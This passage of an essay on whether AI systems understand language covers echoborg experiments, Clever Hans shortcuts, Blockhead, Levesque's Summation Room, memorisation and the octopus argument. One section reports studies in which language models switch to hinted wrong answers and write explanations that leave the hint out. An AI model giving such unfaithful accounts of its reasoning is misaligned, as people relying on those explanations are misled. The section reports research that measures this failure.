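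Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, of the London School of Economics, repeated two of Milgram's pilot studies in *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method* (2014). They also tried the reverse, with a child supplying an adult's words. According to Slate's *new research on cyranoids investigates behavior and identity* (2014), people were fooled just as easily when a 12-year-old boy supplied a professor's words as when the professor supplied the boy's, though they found the professor a bit dim.

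### When a chatbot supplies the words

A year later the same two researchers replaced the hidden person with a program. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) called the result an "echoborg", a person who speaks only the words of a chatbot. The chatbots were Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose, which were much weaker than today's language models and soon lost track of a conversation.

In their first study, participants typed questions to two hidden parties for ten minutes, knowing that one was a person and the other was Cleverbot. All 21 participants who read the replies on a screen correctly identified the human. Another 20 heard the replies spoken by two women sitting in front of them, and 18 still got it right. The human voice and face raised Cleverbot's average rating for humanness from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10 but did little to hide which party was the machine.

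In a second study, participants knew they would be talking either to someone repeating a chatbot's words or to someone pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 participants who read them on a screen, 11 thought a person was making them up, compared with 22 of the 28 who heard them from a woman sitting opposite.

The third study came closest to Milgram's. Participants believed they were simply having a conversation with a stranger, and the researchers told them nothing about chatbots. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who read the replies on a screen said they felt they had been talking to a machine, compared with only 3 of the 20 who sat face to face with a speaker.

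Corti and Gillespie went further than their results when they concluded that the ability to produce sophisticated or even sensible speech plays no part in whether we take someone to have a mind. Fifteen of the 20 people in the face-to-face group suspected that the woman had been acting or giving scripted replies, and some thought she might be very shy or have a disability. On average, the group rated her 2.7 out of 10 for being human-like, no better than the text on the screen. They noticed that the replies were strange, but with a living person in front of them they looked for a human reason. The groups were small, and the replies typically took several seconds to arrive, so the exact proportions deserve less weight than the large gap between them.

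### Where is the understanding?

With Milgram in the next room, it is easy to tell who understood the teachers' questions, because he chose the replies. The speaker may have understood a good deal or very little. One speaker, who was supposed to call Plato a great philosopher, called him a great "falafeler". Like the extra tap Hans gave when a head-jerk came late, this was a small slip in copying that produced a mistake nobody following the conversation would have made. Switching off the radio would have shown where the answers came from. The systems reply to Searle is true in this case but rather dull, because the whole arrangement understands the questions only in the sense that one person in it does.

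When the source is a chatbot, switching off the radio shows that the answers came from the program, but not whether the program understood them, which was our original question. The echoborg does show more clearly than the Chinese room that an arrangement can contain understanding that has no influence on its answers. The woman with the earpiece speaks English and probably understands the questions and most of the replies she gives, but the program determines what she says.

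Searle's argument relies on the man in his room not understanding Chinese. Suppose he did understand it but still followed the rulebook exactly. He would know what the conversation was about, but his answers would be the same. Nobody would take his fluency as proof that the program understood Chinese, so his ignorance seems to be poor evidence that it doesn't. Searle's man carries out every step of the program himself, while the woman only repeats what the chatbot produces, so the parallel is imperfect. But in both cases it makes more sense to look at whatever determines the answers than at the person who delivers them.

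With Cleverbot, that search leads back to people, because the program drew its replies from past conversations with internet users rather than from a script. As a result it had no consistent identity, and the researchers had to supply stock answers to questions about its name, occupation and home town. It lacked the stable set of memories that was the reason to suspect a second mind in the Korean and Chinese version of Searle's room. Like Milgram's schoolboys, it passed on other people's words, but it understood less of the conversation than they did.

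### Shortcuts in trained systems

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the horse's name for a common fault in the systems they train. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it relies on an unintended cue in its training data, called a shortcut, instead of the features that matter for the task. Training makes shortcuts likely because the algorithm strengthens anything that reduces errors, even if it has little to do with what the developers wanted the model to learn.

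*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. It examined an image classifier, of a type older than today's neural networks, that was good at recognising photographs of horses. The researchers used a method that marks the parts of a picture that contribute most to the classifier's decision. In many of the horse pictures, the method marked a line of text in a bottom corner, naming the source of the photograph, rather than the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried this tag. When the researchers removed the tag from such a picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier called the car a horse.

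This is Pfungst's procedure again, with the cue first removed and then put where it would produce a wrong answer. Ordinary testing had missed the fault because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags. The classifier's high score was therefore like Hans's success with von Osten beside him.

### Planting a hint in the question

With language models, researchers usually add a cue rather than take one away. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular option, and see whether the answer changes. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used hints that pointed to wrong answers. In some tests the user suggested an answer, and in others the worked examples before the question all had "A" as the correct option. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage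 points across the two models tested, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The models' written explanations defended the wrong answers without mentioning the hint.

By 2025 developers were training models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and researchers wanted to know whether this reasoning would reveal the hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added remarks to questions, such as that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. When a remark changed the answer, R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described its influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary DeepSeek model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of hints, including answers hidden in the data attached to a question. When a hint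 changed the answer, R1 mentioned it 39 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent.

These percentages measure how honestly a model reports its reasoning, not how often a hint changed its answer. They show that reading a model's account of its reasoning is no substitute for changing the cue, since the model may give a tidy derivation of an answer it took from the hint. A model that explains a concept correctly but can't apply it is a different case, although both are reasons to be careful with explanations.

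Such experiments don't show that the models are simply Clever Hanses. Without his cue, Hans was right about as often as he would have been by guessing. A model whose accuracy falls 36 points when someone plants a misleading hint must have scored at least 36 percent without it, so the hint can't explain the model's ordinary success. Following a hint can also be reasonable. If a professor says that the answer is D, that is some evidence that it is D, and a sensible student who wasn't sure might well change her mind.

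The model's success without the hint could still depend on another shortcut that nobody has thought of, because removing one cue rules out only that cue. Pfungst could rule out every cue from the people present, without knowing what the signal was, by making sure that none of them knew the answer. The closest equivalent for a language model is a question whose answer can't have been in its training data, such as a newly written problem or one that nobody had solved at the time. A correct answer can't then be a copy of somebody else's, though the model might still have reached it by a crude rule that happens to work for problems of that kind. Researchers can look for such rules by varying the problem, or by changing the network's internal states to see which ones its answers depend on.

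A system can use a shortcut for one task and do another properly. The tag in the corner of the photograph helps explain how that classifier recognised horses, but it doesn't show whether the classifier recognised aeroplanes in the same way, so each competence needs its own test. Likewise, a model that passes a fair test in arithmetic may still be guessing from surface cues when it reads a medical scan.

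People use cues as well, and often don't know it. Pfungst asked 12 people to think of words such as "up", "left" or "no", and guessed the right one 73 per cent of the time from small movements of their heads and eyes. In another experiment he asked people to think of "left" or "right", and told them that he would signal his guesses by raising or lowering his arm. One man's eyes at first moved to the side he was thinking of. After about seven trials he was moving them up for "left" and down for "right", imitating Pfungst's arm. The subjects were certain that Pfungst's gestures had no effect on them.

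Corti and Gillespie's participants also relied on a cue: they saw a human face, and most assumed that a person was choosing the words. A face is usually an excellent guide to this, but when the researchers made it misleading, 17 out of 20 participants never suspected a machine. In the study where participants knew that one of the two parties was a chatbot, 18 out of 20 worked out which it was, even though a woman in front of them was speaking its lines. Unlike Hans, who had nothing else to go on when he couldn't see the questioner, they could judge by what was said when they had a reason to.

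## Blockhead, the Summation Room and answering from a table

Corti and Gillespie's participants could usually spot a chatbot by its words once they knew one was there. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that nobody could catch this way because it has a sensible reply ready for anything a questioner might type, but he thought it had no intelligence at all.

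Block argues that because people can type only so much in an hour and English has a finite number of words, the number of conversations two parties could type in an hour is finite, though huge. He imagines a large, well-funded team that goes through all of them and keeps those in which the second party's remarks make sense as replies. To keep the replies consistent, the team writes them as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The team then records these conversations on tape.

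The machine only has to search the tape. When the questioner types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. A design that needs less storage uses a branching tree, with only one reply for each thing the questioner might say at each point. In programming, a lookup table is a list that pairs every possible input with an output. Block said his machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", and other philosophers nicknamed it Blockhead.

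Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy had the same idea 25 years earlier. In 1956 they objected that a machine could pass Turing's test by looking up each reply in a "dictionary". Each entry covers the whole conversation so far, so the machine would seem to remember what the questioner had said ten minutes earlier. The philosopher Jack Copeland quotes their objection in his introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

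### Why the way a reply comes about matters

Block was attacking the view that being intelligent is just being able to behave intelligently. Turing's test is a poor version of this view, because human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply with a question about what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

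Block therefore gave his opponents a stronger definition, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. This definition no longer depends on a judge thinking of clever questions. It also survives the usual objection to behavioural definitions of mental states, which is that people can pretend. Someone can fake a pain perfectly, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without having it. Blockhead was meant to be an example of a system that could. It satisfies the definition but has no intelligence, so whether a system is intelligent must depend partly on how it produces its replies, a doctrine Block called psychologism.

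Block thought that something could be intelligent without producing its replies the way humans do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, we would not call them stupid on discovering that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours. Blockhead rules out one way of producing replies as intelligent but leaves open which others qualify. Block said that his machine lacked a certain "richness" of information processing, which might have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, and he wished he could say more about it.

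The Blockhead and Chinese room arguments reach different conclusions, though Blockhead can look like a Chinese room with the man taken out. Searle concluded that no program is enough for understanding, while Block concluded only that one very stupid program is not enough for intelligence. Block expected that anyone who did build an intelligent machine would do it by giving it ways to learn and solve problems, and he said that the intelligence would then be the machine's own. In a note that mentions Searle's paper, he claimed that some systems in which a little person shuffles all the symbols are intelligent, depending on whether the causal relations among the system's states mirror those among our own mental states. A supporter of strong AI can accept all of Block's claims, provided her program is not a table.

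*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply from 2005, rejects even Block's modest conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious weakness in its behaviour is that its tape runs out. Someone who has talked sensibly for an hour can usually carry on for another ten minutes, but a machine with an hour of tape can't. Block had answered a similar objection by pointing out that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for 500 years. You might reply that people stop because they tire or die, not because they have run out of things to say, but that reply appeals to what goes on inside them, and Block wanted his opponents to admit that this matters.

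### Whose intelligence is it?

Block also said that all the intelligence his machine exhibits is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that conversation. A defender of Turing's test could therefore reply that the conversation is still a sign of real intelligence, though the programmers' rather than the machine's.

Block compared his machine to a two-way radio, which is how Milgram's speakers got their lines. But the person at the other end of a radio hears the question before thinking of an answer, while Blockhead's makers finish their work before the conversation starts. Block also described a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Someone who knows he is doing this can't judge his own chess ability from the games.

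The reply explains why Blockhead's answers are good, but Block denied that borrowing is what makes the machine unintelligent. In a footnote he imagined the same machine arising by cosmic accident. Nobody's intelligence would lie behind its answers, yet it would work the same way and be just as stupid. That seems right. It also means that a system isn't unintelligent simply because its abilities came from other people, since most of ours did too. With a system trained on human writing, it makes more sense to ask whether someone had already thought of a particular reply, as Jones had thought of the pun.

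### How big the table would have to be

Suppose the questioner may use 30 symbols, say the 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks, and types 1,000 characters, which is less than a page. There are 30^1,000 possible strings, or about 10^1,477. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, but even if grammar and good sense left only two choices for each character, there would still be 2^1,000 strings, or about 10^301.

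Block made a similar calculation. He started from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1,500 possible conversations. The tree design needs only one reply to each remark, so only the questioner's 50 sentences add branches, but there are still 10^750 of them.

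Block accepted that such a machine might be impossible to build, but he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable case of sensible conversation without intelligence is enough to refute that claim. He added that the machine might be physically possible somewhere if matter there were infinitely divisible and could hold unlimited information in a small space. Versions that needed less storage might also do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. One would combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with a set of tricks like ELIZA's.

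Copeland replies that the objection works only against a definition of thinking, and that Turing never offered one. Turing proposed passing his test as a criterion for thinking, which requires only that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks. Copeland also quotes a 1952 discussion in which the mathematician Max Newman said that a machine could find the best chess move by analysing every variation, if you didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that this time factor was the one question that would "involve all the real technical difficulty".

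Block and Copeland can both be right, because good conversation can be strong evidence of intelligence even though intelligence doesn't consist in conversing well. Doctors take temperatures to check for infection, even though a fever isn't the infection itself and you can imagine either without the other.

Dennett had already suggested a way to combine the two points when he responded to an early version of Block's paper in 1978. He would have added to the definition a requirement that the system avoid an exponential explosion, meaning that the resources it needs must not multiply with every extra step, as the table's size does with every extra sentence. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the machine's inner workings. It does, but a good conversation is still evidence about those workings. Nobody in a universe like ours could store a reply for every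 conversation, so a system that talks sensibly about anything for an hour must be producing its replies some other way.

### Adding up from a book

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to work out what that something else would have to be. He replaced Chinese with addition because nobody knows what a complete rulebook for Chinese would contain. In his Summation Room, a person who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to use a book to find their total.

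Book A works like Blockhead. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels. At the last level, the person finds the total and copies it out. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding, and would not be adding even if he memorised the whole book. But Levesque points out that Book A can't exist, because it needs 10^200 entries. Even on his generous assumption that the universe has 10^100 atoms, each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries. Storing part of the table wouldn't help much. With 10^20 entries, close to the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, the chance of finding the total for a random list would be one in 10^180.

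Book B is more like a pamphlet. It has one table, which gives the sum of any two single digits in 100 entries, and four short procedures for using it. To add 7 to a running total of 058, the reader looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, and keeps the 5. He then looks up the carried 1 and the next digit, 5, finds 06, and keeps the 6. Finally, he looks up 0 and 0 and finds 00, so the new total is 065. He does this for all twenty digits in the right-hand column, carries whatever is left over to the next column on the left, and continues to the end. A full list takes 600 look-ups. Levesque says that someone who memorises this book has learned to add, since its method is very close to what children learn at school.

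He also considers whether a larger table would let the reader get by without really adding.

| Book | What the reader looks up | Entries in the table | Is the reader adding, according to Levesque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The total of the whole list | 10^200 | No |
| B | The sum of two single digits | 100 | Yes |
| C | The sum of two ten-digit numbers | 10^20 | Yes |
| D | The sum of two two-digit numbers | 10,000 | Yes |

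The reader of Book C goes through the list with a running total and consults an enormous table at each step. Levesque argues that this is ordinary addition in a system with ten billion digits instead of ten. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single look-up in the same table would be enough, and Levesque would not say that the reader knew how to add. The procedure for twenty numbers is easy to extend to thirty, or to longer numbers, while a single look-up does not show how to go further. Levesque's standard is therefore close to understanding in the sense of the ability to apply an idea to new cases.

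Levesque concludes that no book could produce the right totals for lists of this length without teaching its reader to add. A reader who can't look up the answer has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He thinks any procedure that does this for every list deserves to be called addition. Since 1962, mathematicians have had a fast method for multiplying long numbers that is very different from the one children learn, but it is still multiplication. Levesque's view of how to use the word "addition" is persuasive, but he doesn't prove that every workable procedure would qualify.

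Levesque then turns to Searle's claim that he could memorise the rulebook and still understand no Chinese. Levesque argues that long, unrestricted conversation is much more complicated than adding twenty numbers, so he sees no reason to think that anyone could fake the Chinese if nobody can fake the sums. But Searle never said that his rulebook was a table, and it could be the Chinese equivalent of Book B. Levesque also grants that a reader of Book B might not realise that he is adding, or that the symbols are numbers. This hardly matters for addition, just as it hardly mattered for Turing's paper chess machine. But someone who writes perfect Chinese about hamburgers without realising that he is writing about hamburgers is exactly the man Searle described. Levesque gives good reason to think that the rulebook would have to capture a great deal of how Chinese works, but not that the man would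 know what the words refer to.

### How much a language model can store

Like Levesque's books, a language model has a fixed size. No language model can store a reply to every possible prompt, even if prompts are limited to 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 such prompts. If only two tokens made sense at each point, there would still be about 10^30, whereas a model with a trillion parameters has only 10^12 numbers that training can adjust.

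It might still have stored its training text and be handing back pieces of it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a way to measure this. On their approach, a model holds information about a passage if having the model lets you store the passage in fewer bits. Not all of that saving is memorisation, because a model that can do arithmetic will help you store a correct sum it has never seen. They therefore compare it with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language:

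Memorisation of a passage = bits needed with the reference model alone − bits needed with the reference model and the tested model together

The researchers first trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. The amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, the models memorised particular passages until they were near capacity. Given still more text, they memorised less of it and began to rely on general patterns.

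Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit, enough to record a single coin toss, for every 520 tokens. The model therefore can't have kept more than a small part of its training text word for word. The largest model in their experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to bigger models is an extrapolation, but the figure would have to be too low by a very large factor for this model to store all its training text.

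*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared two models of similar size, GPT-Neo and GPT-2, on passages from GPT-Neo's training data. GPT-Neo continued about 40 per cent of them correctly. GPT-2, which was trained on other text, managed about 6 per cent, which suggests roughly how often a model can guess the continuation without having memorised the passage.

Models can also store facts without storing the sentences that state them. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a more conservative calculation that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. On either estimate, a large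 model can answer many factual questions from memory, so we learn little about its other abilities when it gives a correct date of birth.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, bases a philosophical argument on this shortage of space. The models can't memorise enough text to predict missing words from memory, so they must use some other method, which he thinks requires at least inferential semantics. This is a grasp of how words relate to one another, such as knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Referential semantics, which relates words to things in the world, is a separate matter. He argues that anyone who denies that the models have inferential semantics would have to say that they had memorised every inference they make.

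That conclusion doesn't follow, because a system could do something between memorising every inference and grasping how words relate. ELIZA had no table of conversations and no knowledge of fathers, and a large collection of partial rules can do much better than ELIZA without amounting to a full model of the subject. Block's hybrid of stored conversations and tricks would avoid the size argument in much the same way. A language model is not a lookup table, but counting its parameters can't rule out that it is an enormous hybrid of Block's kind.

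### Problems with no answer to look up

A better test is to give models problems that nobody has solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test, set up by the research organisation Epoch AI. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. None of the 68 had a known solution in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a lucky guess or plausible nonsense would score nothing.

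OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, which brought its total to five. Astra disproved one problem in all six attempts and proved another in all four, but 172 attempts at the other problems produced no solutions. On its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI counts 17 problems solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. All the solutions appeared after June, and no model that Epoch AI had tested had a published training cutoff later than that month.

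Astra therefore can't have learned these answers from a published solution, unless it saw one that the experts had missed. It may have remembered useful methods, and it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but mathematicians rely on memory and libraries too. Trying proofs blindly until the checker accepted one would be unlikely to work within a day on a few hundred dollars, let alone six times out of six, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, just as the number of conversations does. Something must have steered the search towards promising steps. We can't tell from the score whether that was a good model of the mathematics or a large stock of rules of thumb, and Epoch AI was still waiting for mathematicians to study the solutions.

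Astra's failures are poor evidence that it relies on retrieval, since human mathematicians had not solved those problems either. Some of the difficulty may also come from Lean. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Erdős, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. According to Epoch AI, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

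When Blockhead makes a pun, Block can point to Jones, who thought of it first. As far as anyone knows, nobody had thought of Astra's five solutions before. By Block's standard, that is a reason to credit Astra with some intelligence of its own, at least in mathematics.

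## The octopus that learned English from an undersea cable

Blockhead's programmers already knew English when they filled its tape, but in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined a learner that starts with no English and has nobody to teach it. Bender and Koller, who both work on language and computing, thought their colleagues were too quick to say that language models understand text. Their paper won an award at a leading conference in the field, and most of the argument since has been about its octopus.

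Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands. They send each other messages along an underwater cable, using telegraphs left behind by earlier visitors. A highly intelligent octopus, O, can't see or visit the islands, but it taps the cable. O knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and after listening long enough it can accurately predict how B will answer A. It also notices that some words turn up in similar places and can often replace one another. But it has never seen the things A and B talk about, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit.

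Eventually O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B. Most of the messages have been small talk, and Bender and Koller accept that O could keep this up. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks how B's attempt went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply.

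Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she is talking about. Bender and Koller say that A would now discover the deception, if she survived the bear.

### Form, meaning and communicative intent

Bender and Koller define form as any observable part of a language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. A communicative intent is what someone is trying to do by speaking, for instance to get a window opened. It always concerns something outside language, which may be a bank account or an imaginary world. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to convey, and understanding as working out i from e.

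People work out what a speaker means in two steps. An expression, e, has a standing meaning, s, which stays the same whenever anyone uses it. The listener recovers s from e, then uses the situation and some guesses about the speaker to work out the intended meaning, i. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", knowing that Napoleon was a French emperor isn't enough. You also have to realise that the photographer wants you to put your hand inside your coat.

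The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.
5. Sensible replies in new situations eventually require a grasp of meaning.
6. So a sensitive enough test will expose any system that has learned only from form.

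Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict text. They allow that a system might learn some meaning if it also had photographs, or text in which people had marked how the sentences relate. This concession matters more now than in 2020, because many current models learn from more than text prediction. The argument applies directly to the first stage of such a model's training, but it can't show that the finished model has learned no meaning.

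### Learning Java without seeing it run

Meaning is easier to pin down in a programming language. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program in the language Java to be the output it gives for each input. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but not on the results of running any of it, and then asking the model for a program's output. They admit that this test is ridiculous, but they want readers to notice that it is unfair because the training data never included what programs do.

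Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that code on GitHub is full of unit tests. Programmers add these lines to check their work, and they specify what result a piece of code should give for a particular input. The two accepted that a model could learn from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

Michael (2020) disagrees in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long analysis of the debate. When a model that predicts the next token reaches the expected result in a unit test, the best prediction is usually the value the program would produce. Training therefore encourages the model to learn what programs do, without anyone labeling unit tests as special. Michael adds that code contains fainter clues, such as the fact that when a program picks an item from a list by number, the number is nearly always within the length of the list.

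Michael's argument is stronger. English text also contains something like unit tests, such as sums with their answers and plans followed by accounts of how they turned out. But he notes that programmers have habits in choosing what to test, and a learner that can only read may be unable to separate those habits from the way Java works. Someone who can run programs would find out by trying a few unusual cases. Models can now do this in the later stages of their training.

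### Why the octopus isn't in a Chinese room

Searle assumed that his room answers perfectly and asked whether it understands. Bender and Koller deny that a system with access to form alone could answer that well for long. Programmers wrote Searle's rulebook, and he didn't care how they had learned what to put in it. The octopus has to work out its own rules from what it overhears, so Bender and Koller's argument is about what a learner can get from its data.

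The systems reply does not apply here, because there is no man to distinguish from the system. O itself listens, learns and answers. It also seems to be conscious, since it gets lonely. It lacks only the connection between English words and the things they stand for, so this case isolates missing reference much better than Searle's does.

Bender and Koller could accept a version of the robot reply. They would expect O to start learning what the words mean if it could visit the islands and watch A and B handle coconuts. Someone who finds the octopus argument convincing therefore has no particular reason to share Searle's view that a camera and arms would add no understanding.

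### What happened to the prediction

Bender and Koller put A's question about the bear to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a more helpful prompt, in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist for advice, and printed the first five continuations it generated. One told him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another told him to strap the sticks to his chest, and a third included "#YouCanDoIt" and then became a news story about a small grizzly. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

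The prediction about arithmetic failed quickly. As Michael reports, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried the prompts later in 2020 on GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, and it got the sums right. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a short paper on teaching the debate, also cites experiments in which small networks learned to add whole numbers.

GPT-3 also gave reasonable advice about the bear, but Branwen had to write the prompts carefully to get it. Michael wasn't impressed, since the training text almost certainly included official advice on dealing with bears. Today's chatbots can answer both questions without special prompts. But their training text probably also includes Bender and Koller's paper and many discussions of it, so good advice about a bear and two sticks is even weaker evidence of understanding than it was in 2020.

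Arithmetic is easier to test fairly, since a pair of ten-digit numbers chosen at random is almost certain to be new. For the Java example, a newly written program would do. For the catapult, you could invent a device from unusual materials, ask the model to find the fault in the design, and then build it with and without that fault. This would also address Bender and Koller's worry that A supplies all the meaning in the replies. A generous reader can find meaning in "Cool idea, great job!", but whether a catapult throws a coconut doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the reply.

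In an online discussion at the 2020 conference, which Michael quotes, Bender said that the point was what was missing from O's input, not really whether O could fool A. Koller was more willing to treat the story as a prediction, and said that unrestricted conversation would eventually reveal that a learner had only seen form. Michael points out that this commits them to little, because if the claim is only that the system will fail some test, no list of passed tests can refute it.

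He also thinks the test was unfair to GPT-2, which was trained to continue web pages. A web page that contains a cry for help may well continue with a joke. Because people often write things that are untrue or silly, a model might be capable of giving the right answer and still predict something else. This defence is reasonable, but it would excuse almost any failure, just as almost any success can be explained away by saying the test was too easy.

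The weak point in the argument is the claim that sensible replies require a grasp of meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. A and O exchange only words. To give good advice about a catapult, O needs to know that ropes stretch and that a longer arm throws further, but it needn't be able to recognise a rope. Bender and Koller respond that people keep finding new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of remarks and replies. That would be true if O worked like Blockhead, but a learner that finds general rules doesn't have to memorise every pair, and O is supposed to be very good at finding patterns. Bender and Koller might still be right that O can't learn meaning, but this needn't show in its conversation.

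### A toehold on dry land

Michael extends the story to ask how much of the meaning is missing. Suppose that O has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool, and from strong to washed out, but doesn't know what the scales refer to. Then it climbs out of the sea, and A shows it something light, something dark, something warm and so on. O can now pick out lavender without having been shown it. Michael asks when O learned the meaning of "lavender", and can only answer that it learned part of it under water and part on land.

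In the same discussion, Bender conceded that language is full of structure, and that a learner with some initial grasp of meaning could in principle use that structure to learn much more. Bender and Koller may therefore be right that text can't supply everything a learner needs, but the missing part could be quite small.

Some evidence supports this. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite one experiment in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colours, and another in which models learned to match their colour words to real colours from a few examples.

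Guerzhoy gives a reason why O might get further than Bender and Koller expect. Any set of messages fits countless theories of what the islanders are talking about, but a sensible learner prefers simpler theories. Astronomers similarly watched lights move across the sky without at first knowing why, and eventually found a theory that was both simple and accurate. Guerzhoy also asks his students what O could learn if the messages changed with the tides, or between day and night. This is a good question because it shows that O is better off than a language model, since an octopus already knows about water, food and darkness and can match words with them.

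If O prefers simple theories of the messages, it can work out which words behave like names for objects and which of those objects float, but not always which things they are. If two kinds of fruit played the same part in everything A and B said, O couldn't tell which was which from any theory of the messages, however simple. In practice, few words are that alike. If the relations among English words matched the relations among things closely enough, and were irregular enough, there might be only one good way to fit the two together. A learner with its own experience of the world could then work out what words refer to without anyone pointing at anything. Researchers have matched the vocabularies of two languages in a similar way. A system that has only text would still lack the experience of things to match the words with.

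Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, think that this demand for contact with the world is too strict. We know about most things indirectly, by building on what other people have found out, and the texts that models learn from contain centuries of that knowledge. People do learn chemistry this way from textbooks, but they can read the textbooks because they already know the language.

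Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, makes that point about readers. We first learn a language by interacting with people, and can then use it to talk about things that aren't in front of us. She and Koller had cited research on children to support this. Toddlers learned a new word from someone who was attending to an object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen, and Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German. These findings show that children need other people. They are weaker support for the claim that meaning can't be learned from form alone, because the children watching television saw pictures along with the words and still didn't learn. They also provide little evidence about a machine that can read trillions of words.

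### Postage stamps and the King of San Francisco

Piantadosi and Hill question whether the octopus is missing anything essential. They say that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. Plenty of words, such as "justice", have no obvious referent, and we can reason perfectly well about a King of San Francisco, who doesn't exist, or think about an accordion the size of an aphid.

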